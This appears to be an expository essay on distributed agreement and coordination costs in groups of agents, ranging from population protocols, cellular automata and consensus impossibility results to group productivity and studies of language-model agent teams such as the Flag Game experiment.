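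$$T=\frac{n-1}{x-y}\left(H_y+H_{x-y}-H_x\right),\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k.$$

For a large group with a fixed percentage lead, this is roughly $\log n$ divided by the lead. The formula gives very different results for clear and close votes:

| Number of agents | Meetings per agent, 60–40 split | Meetings per agent, lead of one vote |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 16 | 98 |
| About 1,000 | 27 | 998 |
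| About 10,000 | 39 | 9,998 |

Multiplying the number of agents by a hundred little more than doubles the meetings each agent needs if one answer has a clear lead, but multiplies them by about a hundred if the lead is a single vote. In a vote that close, two active As and one active B are eventually left among thousands of passive agents, and one of the As has to meet the B by chance. The surviving A must then meet every agent that still reports the wrong answer.

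Where agents can meet only certain others, active support has to move through the network. In the version by Mertzios and colleagues, an active agent passes its activity to the passive agent it meets, so active opponents eventually meet on any connected network. This can be slow. If agents stand in a line and can meet only their immediate neighbours, Draief and Vojnović's bound on the time grows as $n^2\log n$ even when one side has a clear lead.

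More memory can make close votes faster. In *A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021), Doty, Eftekhari and colleagues let agents hold fractions of a vote. Each agent starts with +1 or −1. Equal and opposite votes cancel to 0, and an agent with a vote can give half of it to an agent with 0. The sum of all votes never changes, but a lead of one vote turns into a lead of many agents who each hold a small fraction. Without timing, fractions of every size mix and rarely meet an equal opponent, so the agents also carry a rough clock. With $n$ agents, the time then grows only as $\log n$ in even the closest vote, and so does the number of states each agent needs. For a million agents, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. *Space-Optimal Majority in Population Protocols* (2017) proves that any method that is always right and clearly faster than linear needs about $\log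 n$ states, under conditions that all methods known at the time met.

A group can instead accept occasional errors. In one three-state rule, an agent becomes blank when it meets one with a different answer, then adopts the answer of the next non-blank agent it meets. According to Doty and colleagues, this takes time of order $\log n$ for $n$ agents and is very probably right if the majority's lead is well above the square root of the group's size (1,000 for a group of a million). But this result requires that any two agents can meet. Mertzios and colleagues constructed networks on which the same rule very probably settles on the minority's answer, even though the minority's size grows only as the logarithm of the group's.

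### When agents see only their neighbours

The density classification problem involves no chance meetings. It concerns cellular automata, in this case rings of cells that are each either 0 or 1. All the cells update at the same moment by the same rule, which depends only on a cell's own state and the states of a few neighbours. The cells should all end as 1 if most of them started as 1, and all as 0 if most started as 0.

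The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, can leave a ring in permanent disagreement. A ring of nine cells that starts as 111110000 never changes, because every cell already agrees with at least one neighbour.

Cleverer rules do better, but none is perfect. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single one-dimensional, two-state rule without randomness can classify every row correctly, however many neighbours each cell uses. The rule of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin, in which a cell's next state depends on cells up to three away in each direction, was long the best known attempt. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) reports that it succeeds for 97 per cent of densities (proportions of 1s) on a ring of 149 cells. This figure gives nearly unanimous rows as much weight as closely divided ones. Random rows are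 a harder test, because about 95 per cent of them have between 62 and 87 ones. *Solving two-dimensional density classification problem with two probabilistic cellular automata* (2015) notes that the best rules by then came from evolutionary search, but they too are only approximate.

The problem disappears if the cells may use two rules in succession. Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, begins with a traffic rule, under which each 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell holds a 0. This keeps the number of 1s constant but spreads them out. The cells then switch to the local majority rule. On the ring that had been stuck, the traffic rule runs for three steps:

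111110000 → 111101000 → 111010100 → 110101010

The only two neighbours that still match are both 1s, because there are more 1s than 0s. The majority rule then lets that block grow for four steps:

110101010 → 111010101 → 111101011 → 111110111 → 111111111

The cells still have only two values and see only their nearest neighbours, but they must all change rules at the same moment. *Deterministic Computing Mechanism for Perfect Density Classification* (2016) gives switching times that depend on the length of the ring, so the cells need an outside clock set for that length. Random choice can largely replace the clock. If each cell picks one of the two rules at random at every step, the probability of a wrong result can be made as small as one likes, though never zero, according to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016).

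### Learning from uncertain evidence

In all these votes, the correct answer is a fact about the agents' own starting states. But groups often need to learn about the world from evidence that may mislead them. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and an agent has to find out which. With unlimited memory, it could count the heads and tails and become as sure as it liked.

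Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out in 1970 how well an agent with only $m$ memory states can do. One can picture the states as the rungs of a ladder. The agent goes up a rung after heads and down a rung after tails, and it answers according to the end it is nearer to. On the top and bottom rungs it ignores most contrary tosses, so it spends nearly all its time at one end or the other. If the coin favours heads, the agent spends $(0.6/0.4)^{m-1}$ times as long at the top as at the bottom. Its long-run chance of being wrong is therefore close to

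$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^{\,m-1}},$$

which is 16 per cent with five rungs and 2.5 per cent with ten. Hellman and Cover proved that no agent with $m$ states can beat this limit, however many tosses it sees. Extra evidence eventually stops helping such an agent, but a little extra memory helps a lot.

A group might get around the limit by passing information along. In *On Learning with Finite Memory*, Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012) studied an endless chain of agents who decide one after another. Each receives one private signal, sees only the last $K$ decisions, and chooses between two answers. The signals have bounded strength, meaning none can shift the odds by more than a fixed factor. One toss of the coin, for example, shifts them by a factor of 1.5.

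If each agent sees only one earlier decision ($K=1$), no set of rules can make the probability of a correct decision approach 1. In the coin example, the first agent is right 60 per cent of the time. The second has its own toss and the first agent's decision, which are equally reliable, so it is right 60 per cent of the time whichever it follows. Every later agent is in the same position.

When each agent can see two earlier decisions ($K=2$), some rules make the probability that later agents are right approach 1. Two yes-or-no decisions have four possible combinations, so they can convey more than the current best guess. But no value of $K$ guarantees that mistakes will ever stop. The rules must allow contrary signals to overturn a wrong answer, and because no signal is conclusive, misleading ones will sometimes overturn a right answer too. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, even a chain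 with $K=1$ can eventually settle on the truth for good.

The rules for $K=2$ are elaborate, and a designer has to assign them to the agents. Agents who each try to make the best decision for themselves fail to learn, much like the members of an information cascade. Drakopoulos and colleagues found that agents who also care about the accuracy of everyone after them, with less weight on more distant agents, still fail in every equilibrium. These agents have the same memory and signals as the agents that succeed under the designer's rules, and there are infinitely many of them.

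### When more memory makes a group worse

A designer can give agents more memory without making them do worse, since the rule can leave the extra memory unused. But agents that use all their memory in a fixed way may do worse with more of it. *Getting closer to the goal by being less capable* (Manrique, Klein and colleagues, 2019) reports this result for the steering model from the first section, which is loosely based on how fly larvae crawl.

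In the main simulations, 101 agents jointly steer one body, and at each step every agent pushes it left or right. The agents then learn whether the body's alignment with the target has improved, and they remember the last $m$ outcomes. A strategy is a table that lists a push for each of the $2^m$ possible histories. Each agent receives two random tables at the start and uses whichever has the better record so far.

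The body ended up closest to the target when the memory length $m$ was 5. With $m=1$ only four different tables exist, and with $m=2$ only sixteen, so many agents hold the same ones, push the same way and make the body zigzag. With a long memory, so many tables are possible that hardly any two agents share one. Their pushes become almost independent, and the body wanders. At intermediate lengths, groups of agents with opposing strategies partly cancel each other's pushes, which keeps the turns moderate. The advantage of an intermediate memory grew when the researchers sometimes fed the agents false outcomes. The best length also rises slightly with the number of agents, according to *Smarter Parts Make Collective Systems Too Stubborn*.

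Manrique and colleagues varied memory only in simulations. They filmed real larvae to compare the shape of their paths with the model's, and they present the model as minimal. Its agents are also poorly equipped to use a long memory. A larger $m$ makes the tables longer, but each agent still has only two, chosen at random, and cannot write a better one. An agent that could learn its own strategy might well benefit from remembering more.

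The first premise is therefore true of all these groups, but agents with limited memory can still agree, and can even agree on the correct answer. Limited memory restricts which questions a group can settle, and how quickly and reliably it can settle them. The rule by which agents interact matters more than the number of agents.

All these rules also need someone to set the question and the possible answers beforehand. If each of the six lines in the workshop planners' plan had two options, they could use the four-state rule for all six at once, with each planner needing $4^6 = 4{,}096$ states, or twelve bits of memory. If no line was tied, they would all reach the same plan, but its parts might not fit together, as with any line-by-line vote.

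## How agents with partial views come to hold incompatible states

In the previous section, one shared rule reconciled the votes. The argument's second premise covers agents without such a rule and claims that parts nobody reconciles come to conflict. This can happen with only two agents and one number, even if neither agent makes a mistake.

### Two correct edits and a wrong total

Suppose the workshop planners keep the total number of registrations in a shared file, and the total is 60. One agent has received five new registrations and another has received three.

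1. Agent A reads 60.
2. Agent B reads 60.
3. Agent A adds five and writes 65.
4. Agent B adds three and writes 63.

Suppose two agents each read a headcount of 60 from a shared file. One adds five people and writes 65, then the other adds three to the 60 it read and writes 63. The total should be 68, but both agents added correctly, and nothing in the file shows that five people are missing. Database engineers call this a lost update, and *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* lists it among the standard errors that can occur when several users change a database at once. A larger memory would not have helped, because both agents remembered the number they had read. More agents would have made the error worse. If ten agents all read 60 before any of them writes, nine of the ten updates are lost.

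Language-model agents make this error too. *S-Bus* (2026), which proposes software to prevent it, reports a test in which four agents wrote to the same entry at the same time. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. The set-up made this almost certain, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. *S-Bus* also cites a review of 200 records from working systems, in which consistency errors accounted for 23 to 31 per cent of the failures in one popular framework for building agents.

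*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents that received their assignments in advance with teams that had to divide the work among themselves. Agents in the self-organising teams edited the same file at the same time, rewrote each other's files, and started on functions before the parts those functions depended on were ready. These teams failed substantially more tests and gained less speed from working in parallel. The difference in speed was greatest on the most parallel tasks, so assigning work in advance helps even when the work is easy to divide.

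A common remedy for lost updates is to give each entry a version number, so the system can reject a write if the entry has changed since the agent read it. Agent B's write would fail, and B would then read 65 and write 68. But checking only the entry being written would not have prevented the workshop conflict, because the planner who booked the hall had read the date and written to a different line, which nobody else had touched.

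*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) gives a better condition for software projects: an agent's edit is sound if the files it has read stay unchanged while it works, even if other files change. A manager can therefore prevent many conflicts by giving each agent separate files, but agents will still need to share some files, and the system has to monitor those.

### Stale, conflicting and rival states

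States can be incompatible in at least three ways. A state is stale if it was right when the agent formed it but the facts have since changed, like the planner's belief that the workshop was on Thursday. Two states conflict if each would be acceptable alone but they cannot be combined, as when two people work towards different valid solutions of the same Sudoku. Agents hold rival interpretations if they have seen different evidence about the same fact and reasonably drawn different conclusions.

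An agent can correct a stale state by reading the record again. Rereading does not help the Sudoku solvers, who have both read the grid correctly and only need to choose one solution. Agents with rival interpretations have to combine their evidence, because if they just choose one interpretation, they might choose the wrong one.

### Why two generals can never be certain

All these remedies require communication, and a sender often cannot tell whether or when a message has arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes what a group can know under this uncertainty. It calls a fact distributed knowledge if someone could deduce it by combining everything the members know. If one planner knows that the workshop is on Friday and another knows that the hall booking is for Thursday, the group has distributed knowledge of the clash, even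 though no member knows of it. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

These further levels can change what people can work out. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father repeatedly asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both keep answering no. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both answer no the first time and yes the second, because each realizes that the other would have answered yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, so telling each of them privately would not have helped. The public announcement helps because it also lets each child know that the other knows.

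Some tasks require common knowledge. The best-known example is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, so neither will attack without being certain that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose every message does get through.

1. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and B receives the message. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack.
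2. B sends a confirmation, and A receives it. B does not know that it arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it, so B will not attack.
3. A confirms the confirmation, and B receives it. Now A is unsure whether this last message arrived, and the generals are no closer to an attack.

No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together if any message may be lost. Suppose some plan worked, and consider the one that needs the fewest messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. The only exception is a plan that uses no messages, and in that case B has never heard of the attack.

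Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, and that unreliable messages cannot create it. Even reliable messages cannot create it if their timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver does not know when the message was sent, so it has to wait another second to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further level of knowledge takes another second. If every message took exactly one second, both sides would have common knowledge after that second.

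This problem is less serious for real groups, because they rarely need certainty or perfect timing. As Halpern and Moses note, the generals could settle for a high probability of attacking together. Suppose A sends five messengers with the same order and attacks regardless, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If the enemy has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each messenger, A attacks alone only once in 100,000 times. Groups can also reach a weaker form of common knowledge, in which all members learn a fact within a short time of one another. This would be enough for the planners, who only need the right date before somebody books the hall.

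### Deciding when one member may have stopped

The generals need to act at the same moment, and their messages may get lost. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, removed both difficulties and found that agreement still could not be guaranteed. In their problem, each of two or more processes starts with a 0 or a 1. All processes that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. The assumptions are exact:

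- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but can take any length of time to do so.
- Processes can run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks.
- At most one process may stop, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is merely slow.
- Every process follows a fixed rule with no random choices.
- Every process has unlimited memory.

Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee that even one process ever decides. In the proof, a situation is open if the group could still decide either way. The proof has two steps.

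The first step shows that at least one starting position is open. Suppose none were. Then some starting positions would always lead to 0 and others always to 1. Changing the processes' starting values one at a time can turn a position of one kind into a position of the other, so at some point changing a single process's value must switch the outcome. But if that process stopped before doing anything, the others would behave identically in both positions and reach the same decision, so the two positions could not have had different outcomes.

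The second step shows that the group can stay in open situations forever, even though the network eventually delivers every message. The network can delay any given message until a moment when delivering it leaves the situation open. If there were no such moment, the outcome would depend on a single step by one process, and if that process stopped just then, the others could not decide.

A group that avoids conflicting decisions may wait forever, while one that refuses to wait risks making them. The theorem does not depend on limited memory, predict incompatible states, or establish how likely an endless delay is. Fischer and colleagues concluded that designers should make more realistic assumptions about timing or accept weaker guarantees.

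Some practical systems use timeouts, so processes treat a member as stopped if it has been silent for too long. This guess may be wrong, so the Paxos protocol requires a majority to accept each decision. A mistaken timeout can then delay a decision but cannot produce two different ones. Other systems let processes toss coins when they cannot settle on a value. An endless delay would then require an endless run of unlucky tosses, which has probability zero.

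A related limit applies to shared records. Suppose two offices each keep a copy of the workshop plan, and the connection between them fails. An agent in one office changes the date, and then an agent in the other looks it up. The second office can return the old date, which makes the record inconsistent, or give no answer until the connection is restored, which makes the record unavailable. Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002) that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability when such breaks can occur. Some agents hold outdated states because a designer chose to have the system return an old answer rather than none.

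### Tasks that need no coordination

Many tasks require neither a joint decision nor an up-to-date record. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, describe a theorem that separates these tasks from the rest. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A task is monotonic if new facts can add to its conclusions but never overturn any. If $P(S)$ is the set of conclusions that follow from a set of facts $S$, this means that

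$$S\subseteq T\quad\text{implies}\quad P(S)\subseteq P(T).$$

According to the theorem, a group of machines can do a task consistently without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic. "Consistently" means that the result does not depend on the order in which messages arrive. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) explains that machines that never wait for one another may receive the same events in different orders, so a result that depended on the order would differ between them. "Coordination" means exchanging messages only to establish that no machine has anything to add. These messages would be necessary even if one machine already held all the data.

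In a deadlock, several programs are stuck because each is waiting for another in a circle. When the programs run on several machines, each machine has information about only some of them, so the machines share what they have. A machine that finds a circle can report it immediately, because further information about waiting programs will not break that circle.

Garbage collection means deleting data that no program can reach any more. One machine may find no route to an item while another machine holds the missing link, so the first cannot safely delete the item until it can confirm that it has received all the information from the other machines.

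The workshop plan involves both kinds of conclusion. While the plan stays fixed, an agent that notices a clash can report it without consulting anyone, but declaring the plan free of clashes requires checking every pair of lines. The majority votes in the previous section are not monotonic either. A late vote can reverse the result, so those agents had to keep revising their answers.

Programmers can often make a task monotonic by storing its data differently. Conflict-free replicated data types let copies receive changes in any order and still merge into the same state. The two agents could each add names to a list of registrations instead of overwriting one total, and merging the lists would give all 68 people. Deletions can go into a second list that also only grows. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an Amazon shopping cart that works this way. Only the checkout needs coordination, because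 an item that arrives afterwards would be lost. Even the checkout can avoid coordination if the customer's device sends the servers a list of all the changes they have to process before completing it.

But copies can merge without losing any updates, agree with each other, and still produce a bad plan. Suppose the hall seats 65. Both agents see 60 registrations, and each correctly concludes that there is room for its own newcomers. The merged list has 68 names, because new registrations could overturn the conclusion that there was still room. Online shops have the same problem when they sell the last item twice. Many apologise to one of the customers, which may cost less than preventing the double sale.

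The theorem's "only if" also depends on what the machines know in advance, because something settled beforehand, such as a common clock or a division of responsibility, can make waiting unnecessary. According to *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014), the "only if" fails when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages to everyone. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that machines can do some further tasks without coordination if they can tell that certain facts do not exist. For example, if one planner makes all the hall bookings, it knows that a booking missing from its notes was never made.

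The second premise is therefore too broad. Agents come to hold incompatible states by default when new facts can overturn their conclusions and nothing reconciles those conclusions. When new facts only add conclusions and never overturn earlier ones, agents can work separately and combine their findings later, in any order.

### The Flag Game

Rival interpretations are harder to detect than stale states because a version number cannot reveal them. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied rival interpretations in groups of language-model agents. The peak at 16 agents that NTT Research reported comes from this experiment.

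In each game, the computer picks one of 28 flags made of stripes and triangles. Each agent sees a randomly chosen piece that covers a sixteenth of the flag, and the group has to name the country. Some pieces identify the flag clearly, while others fit several countries. The agents communicate in one of three ways:

- **Pairwise:** a randomly chosen speaker sends a randomly chosen listener the name of a country and, in most runs, a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers at most eight messages.
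- **Broadcast:** all agents report in each round and then see everyone else's current reports.
- **Manager:** the agents report to a manager who sees no part of the flag, and the manager's answer counts as the group's.

A game ends early if all agents name the same country in five consecutive checks. Otherwise it ends after a number of rounds proportional to the group's size. Most runs used GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and some smaller tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

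Pavlova and Tanaka tested the effect of group size by having groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents talk in pairs, with 40 games planned for each size. Mean accuracy, the average share of agents who named the right country at the end, was higher than before the agents talked. It peaked in groups of 16 and declined in larger ones. The researchers counted a group as agreeing if at least 85 per cent of its agents named the same country, and as split if no country reached that level but at least two had 25 per cent each. The table shows how the results vary with these thresholds.

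| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% | 0–11% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% | 0–21% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% | 0–32% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% | 0–26% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% | 0–29% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% | 0–5% |

The study's evidence that larger groups split more often is stronger than its evidence that they are less accurate. Its percentages correspond to 37 or 38 games at each group size. Groups of 4 agents agreed on a wrong answer in at least ten games and split in at most nine, while groups of 128 never agreed on a wrong answer and split in at least 21. Chance is very unlikely to explain differences that large. But groups of 16 agreed on the right answer in 19 or 20 games and groups of 64 in 14 to 16, a difference that chance could easily produce.

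In one game with the French flag, for example, a group of four agents had too little decisive evidence, a group of sixteen agreed on France, and a group of sixty-four split between France and Peru. The French flag has vertical stripes of blue, white and red, and the Peruvian flag has vertical stripes of red, white and red. A piece with blue rules out Peru, but a piece from the border between white and red fits both countries.

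Pavlova and Tanaka explain the splits with a simple model. Some pieces convince an agent of the true country, some convince it of a rival country, and the rest leave it unsure. Convinced agents keep their answers, and unsure agents copy others. A small group may have no convinced agents, and it can then agree on either answer by chance. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, observed this among 24 GPT-4o agents choosing one of three names for an object. No name was correct and the agents began without a preference, but they came to agree on one name, which varied between runs. Copying can thus remove incompatible states even when no evidence favors any answer.

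A large group usually contains convinced agents on both sides, and neither side can convert the other. In the model's main example, about 29 per cent of pieces favour the true country and 16 per cent favour the rival. The chance that a group contains both kinds of convinced agent is then 34 per cent for four agents and 93 per cent for 16. If the unsure agents copy without bias, a very large group settles with about 65 per cent of its agents on the true country, and adding more agents does not change that share.

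The model accounts for the splits better than for the peak in accuracy. If the mix of evidence stays the same, the model's mean accuracy does not peak at an intermediate group size. A peak appears, at 32 agents, only when the calculation uses the mix measured in each game. The researchers also chose some of the model's values to match the observed trends.

They also tested how far good evidence spreads. In games with the German flag, they replaced one piece in eight with a piece that clearly identified Germany. After ten rounds, this raised mean accuracy by about 40 percentage points in groups of eight but by only about 17 points in groups of 128, even though the proportion of good evidence was the same.

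The agents mainly exchange conclusions, such as "The flag is Peru's," with at most a sentence of explanation, and this probably contributes to the splits. One more piece of evidence can refute such a conclusion. If the agents instead shared facts that later evidence will not overturn, such as "The flag has a blue stripe," the group would soon rule out Peru.

The instructions and communication method also made a large difference to accuracy. In groups of eight using broadcast, accuracy rose from 54 to 81 per cent as the instructions told agents to give more weight to others' reports. In groups of 16 talking in pairs, agents did best when they relied fairly strongly on others, and did worse at the strongest level of reliance because they adopted more wrong answers. With the same observers, a GPT-5.4 manager was right 57 per cent of the time and a GPT-4o manager about 48 per cent.

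Mixed teams of the two models did best under broadcast, possibly because the models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named countries that did not fit. But Pavlova and Tanaka ran all these comparisons with 8 or 16 agents, so the results do not show whether a better arrangement would keep 128 agents from splitting.

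Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their findings directly to working systems, since the results depend on the flags, the prompts and the format of the agents' memory. The main results on group size also come from GPT-4o, now an old model. The most important gap for the argument about limited memory is that every agent could remember eight messages, whatever the size of its group. That was enough to remember a message from every other member of a group of eight, but from at most eight of the other 127 members in a group of 128. Because the experiment did not vary this limit, it cannot show whether agents with more memory would have resolved their disagreement.

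## The cost of coordination and how it grows with numbers

The argument's third premise is that reconciling agents' states takes work, which grows with the number of agents. Larger groups do worse only where this work grows faster than the added agents' contributions.

### Counting the links

A group of $n$ members contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, since each member can pair with $n-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. Four workshop planners form 6 pairs, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. If everyone has to stay in touch with everyone else, growing from ten members to a hundred multiplies the number of links by 110.

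Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why large software projects run late. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. Besides adding links, newcomers have to learn the project from the people who would otherwise be finishing it, and someone has to divide the work again. Brooks admitted that the law was an oversimplification, and in the 1995 edition he discussed a simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick in which extra people always made a late project more expensive but did not always delay it further.

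Suppose every member of a group is linked to every other, and each link takes up 1 per cent of both members' working time. In a group of ten, each member spends 9 per cent of their time on links, and the group does the work of 9.1 people. A group of fifty does the work of 25.5 people. In a group of a hundred, each member has 1 per cent of their time left for other work, and the group does the work of one person.

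The hundred get much more work done if they don't all talk to each other. If 99 of them report to a manager, the manager spends 99 per cent of their time on links, the others spend 1 per cent each, and the group does the work of 98 people. But this works only if 1 per cent of the manager's time is enough to settle one worker's conflicts with the other 98. The manager also has time for only one more worker. If the hundred instead form ten teams of ten, with everyone in a team talking to each other and the ten team leaders doing the same, there are 495 links and the group does the work of 90 people. The time spent on coordination therefore depends at least as much on who has to talk to whom as on the number of members.

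### Lost effort and lost coordination

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its process loss. Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they combined their abilities in the best possible way. Process loss is the shortfall that occurs when they try less hard than they could or when their efforts fit together badly.

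The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann had already measured such losses in the 1880s by comparing how hard men could pull or push alone and in groups. In the figures he published in 1913, men working in pairs each managed 93 per cent of what one man managed alone, men in threes 85 per cent, and men in eights 49 per cent. Seven men at 56 per cent each and eight men at 49 per cent each both pulled 3.92 times as hard as one man, so the eighth man added nothing.

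These averages can't show whether the men pulled less hard or pulled at different moments. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two by having blindfolded people pull a rope with assistants behind them who only pretended to pull. Nobody else's pull could interfere, but people still pulled less hard when they thought one or two others were helping. Thinking there were more than two helpers made little further difference.

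*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) measured lost effort and lost coordination by having people shout. Groups of six produced only 36 per cent of the sound that their members' individual shouts would have predicted. People who shouted alone, but believed that five others were shouting with them, produced 74 per cent. Lost effort therefore accounts for 26 of the 64 missing percentage points, and lost coordination for the other 38. The third premise concerns lost coordination, because someone who merely tries less hard does not create a conflict that others have to resolve.

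Pulling and shouting are simple tasks in which members can do little for each other. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) compared groups with individuals as a task became more complex. They asked 1,200 people to assign students to rooms, making the students as satisfied as possible while following rules about who could live near whom. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex without changing its nature. Everyone first worked alone. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work either alone again or in groups of three, and compared each group with the same number of people working separately.

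On the complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and scored more points per minute than the most efficient one. On the simple versions they did neither. The gains from working together began to outweigh the process losses at intermediate complexity. Groups also tried more solutions and found better ones than all but the highest-scoring individuals. The complex versions had more rules connecting the students, and groups gained most on them, so these results count against the idea that interdependence always makes groups less worthwhile. But three people working on one shared plan have only three links to maintain.

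### Gunther's scalability law

A formula by the computer performance analyst Neil Gunther shows how coordination can make total output fall. He developed it in the 1990s for computers with many processors and called it the universal scalability law:

$$C(N)=\frac{N}{1+a(N-1)+bN(N-1)}.$$

$C(N)$ is the output of $N$ agents as a multiple of one agent's output. Suppose one agent takes an hour to finish a job, and $N$ agents each start one such job.

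- **Work:** If the agents never got in each other's way, they would finish $N$ jobs in one hour. This gives the $N$ on top and the 1 below.
- **Waiting:** Each job needs a share $a$ of an hour with something that only one agent can use at a time, such as a file or a manager. In the worst case an agent waits for all the others, which adds $a(N-1)$ hours.
- **Updating:** Each agent has to take in what every other agent has changed. That makes $N(N-1)$ updates, because A learning from B and B learning from A are separate updates. If each one delays the whole group by $b$ hours, they add $bN(N-1)$ hours.

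If $b$ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, an older result about the limits of parallel computing. Output then keeps rising but never exceeds $1/a$. If $b$ is above zero, the bottom of the fraction eventually grows with the square of $N$ while the top grows only with $N$, so output falls. Dividing the bottom by $N$ gives the time per job,

$$\frac{1-a}{N}+a-b+bN,$$

which is lowest, and output therefore highest, when $N=\sqrt{(1-a)/b}$.

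With $a=0.03$ and $b=0.0005$, each job needs the shared resource for just under two minutes, and each update takes less than two seconds. Output still peaks at only about 44 agents:

| Agents | Output with waiting only ($b=0$) | Output with waiting and updating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 44 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 32.3 | 1.9 |

Updates take up very little time in a group of ten but nearly all of it in a group of a thousand. Making updates faster helps only a little, because the best group size depends on the square root of $b$. Halving $b$ raises the best size only from 44 agents to 62.

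The decline depends on the assumption that each update delays everyone. If agents can all take in their updates at the same time, the delay is $b(N-1)$, and output levels off near 33 times that of one agent instead of falling. The formula therefore does not prove that large groups must do worse, but it does show what to measure, namely how much agents wait for shared resources and how many updates hold up the whole group. It counts only the number of finished jobs, not their quality.

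### Teams of language models on one budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single language-model agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, with the same prompts and tools throughout. The teams worked in one of four ways:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
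- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also contact each other.

The table shows the single agents' average success rates and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored, relative to those rates.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
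|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The results range from a gain of 80.8 per cent on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0 per cent on planning, and they average almost exactly zero. Financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft planning tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only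 the crafting needed doing. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on these tasks.

Kim and colleagues' figures give reason to doubt their description of the computing budgets as matched. Teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as single agents and achieved far fewer successes per thousand tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The mismatch is less likely to explain the losses on planning, since extra computation should have helped the teams there too.

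In the study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave. Overall, single agents failed on 53 per cent of tasks and independent teams on 63 per cent, which is about 1.2 times as often. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because they did not vote. The final step only joined their answers together, so their poor results are not evidence against majority voting.

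The study also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less left to gain and the cost of coordination remains. This finding gave the journal version its title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The idea is plausible, but the exact threshold is uncertain, because with only six sets of tasks it is hard to separate the effect of a single agent's success rate from the effect of the type of task. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the evidence for the statistical term behind the threshold became only suggestive.

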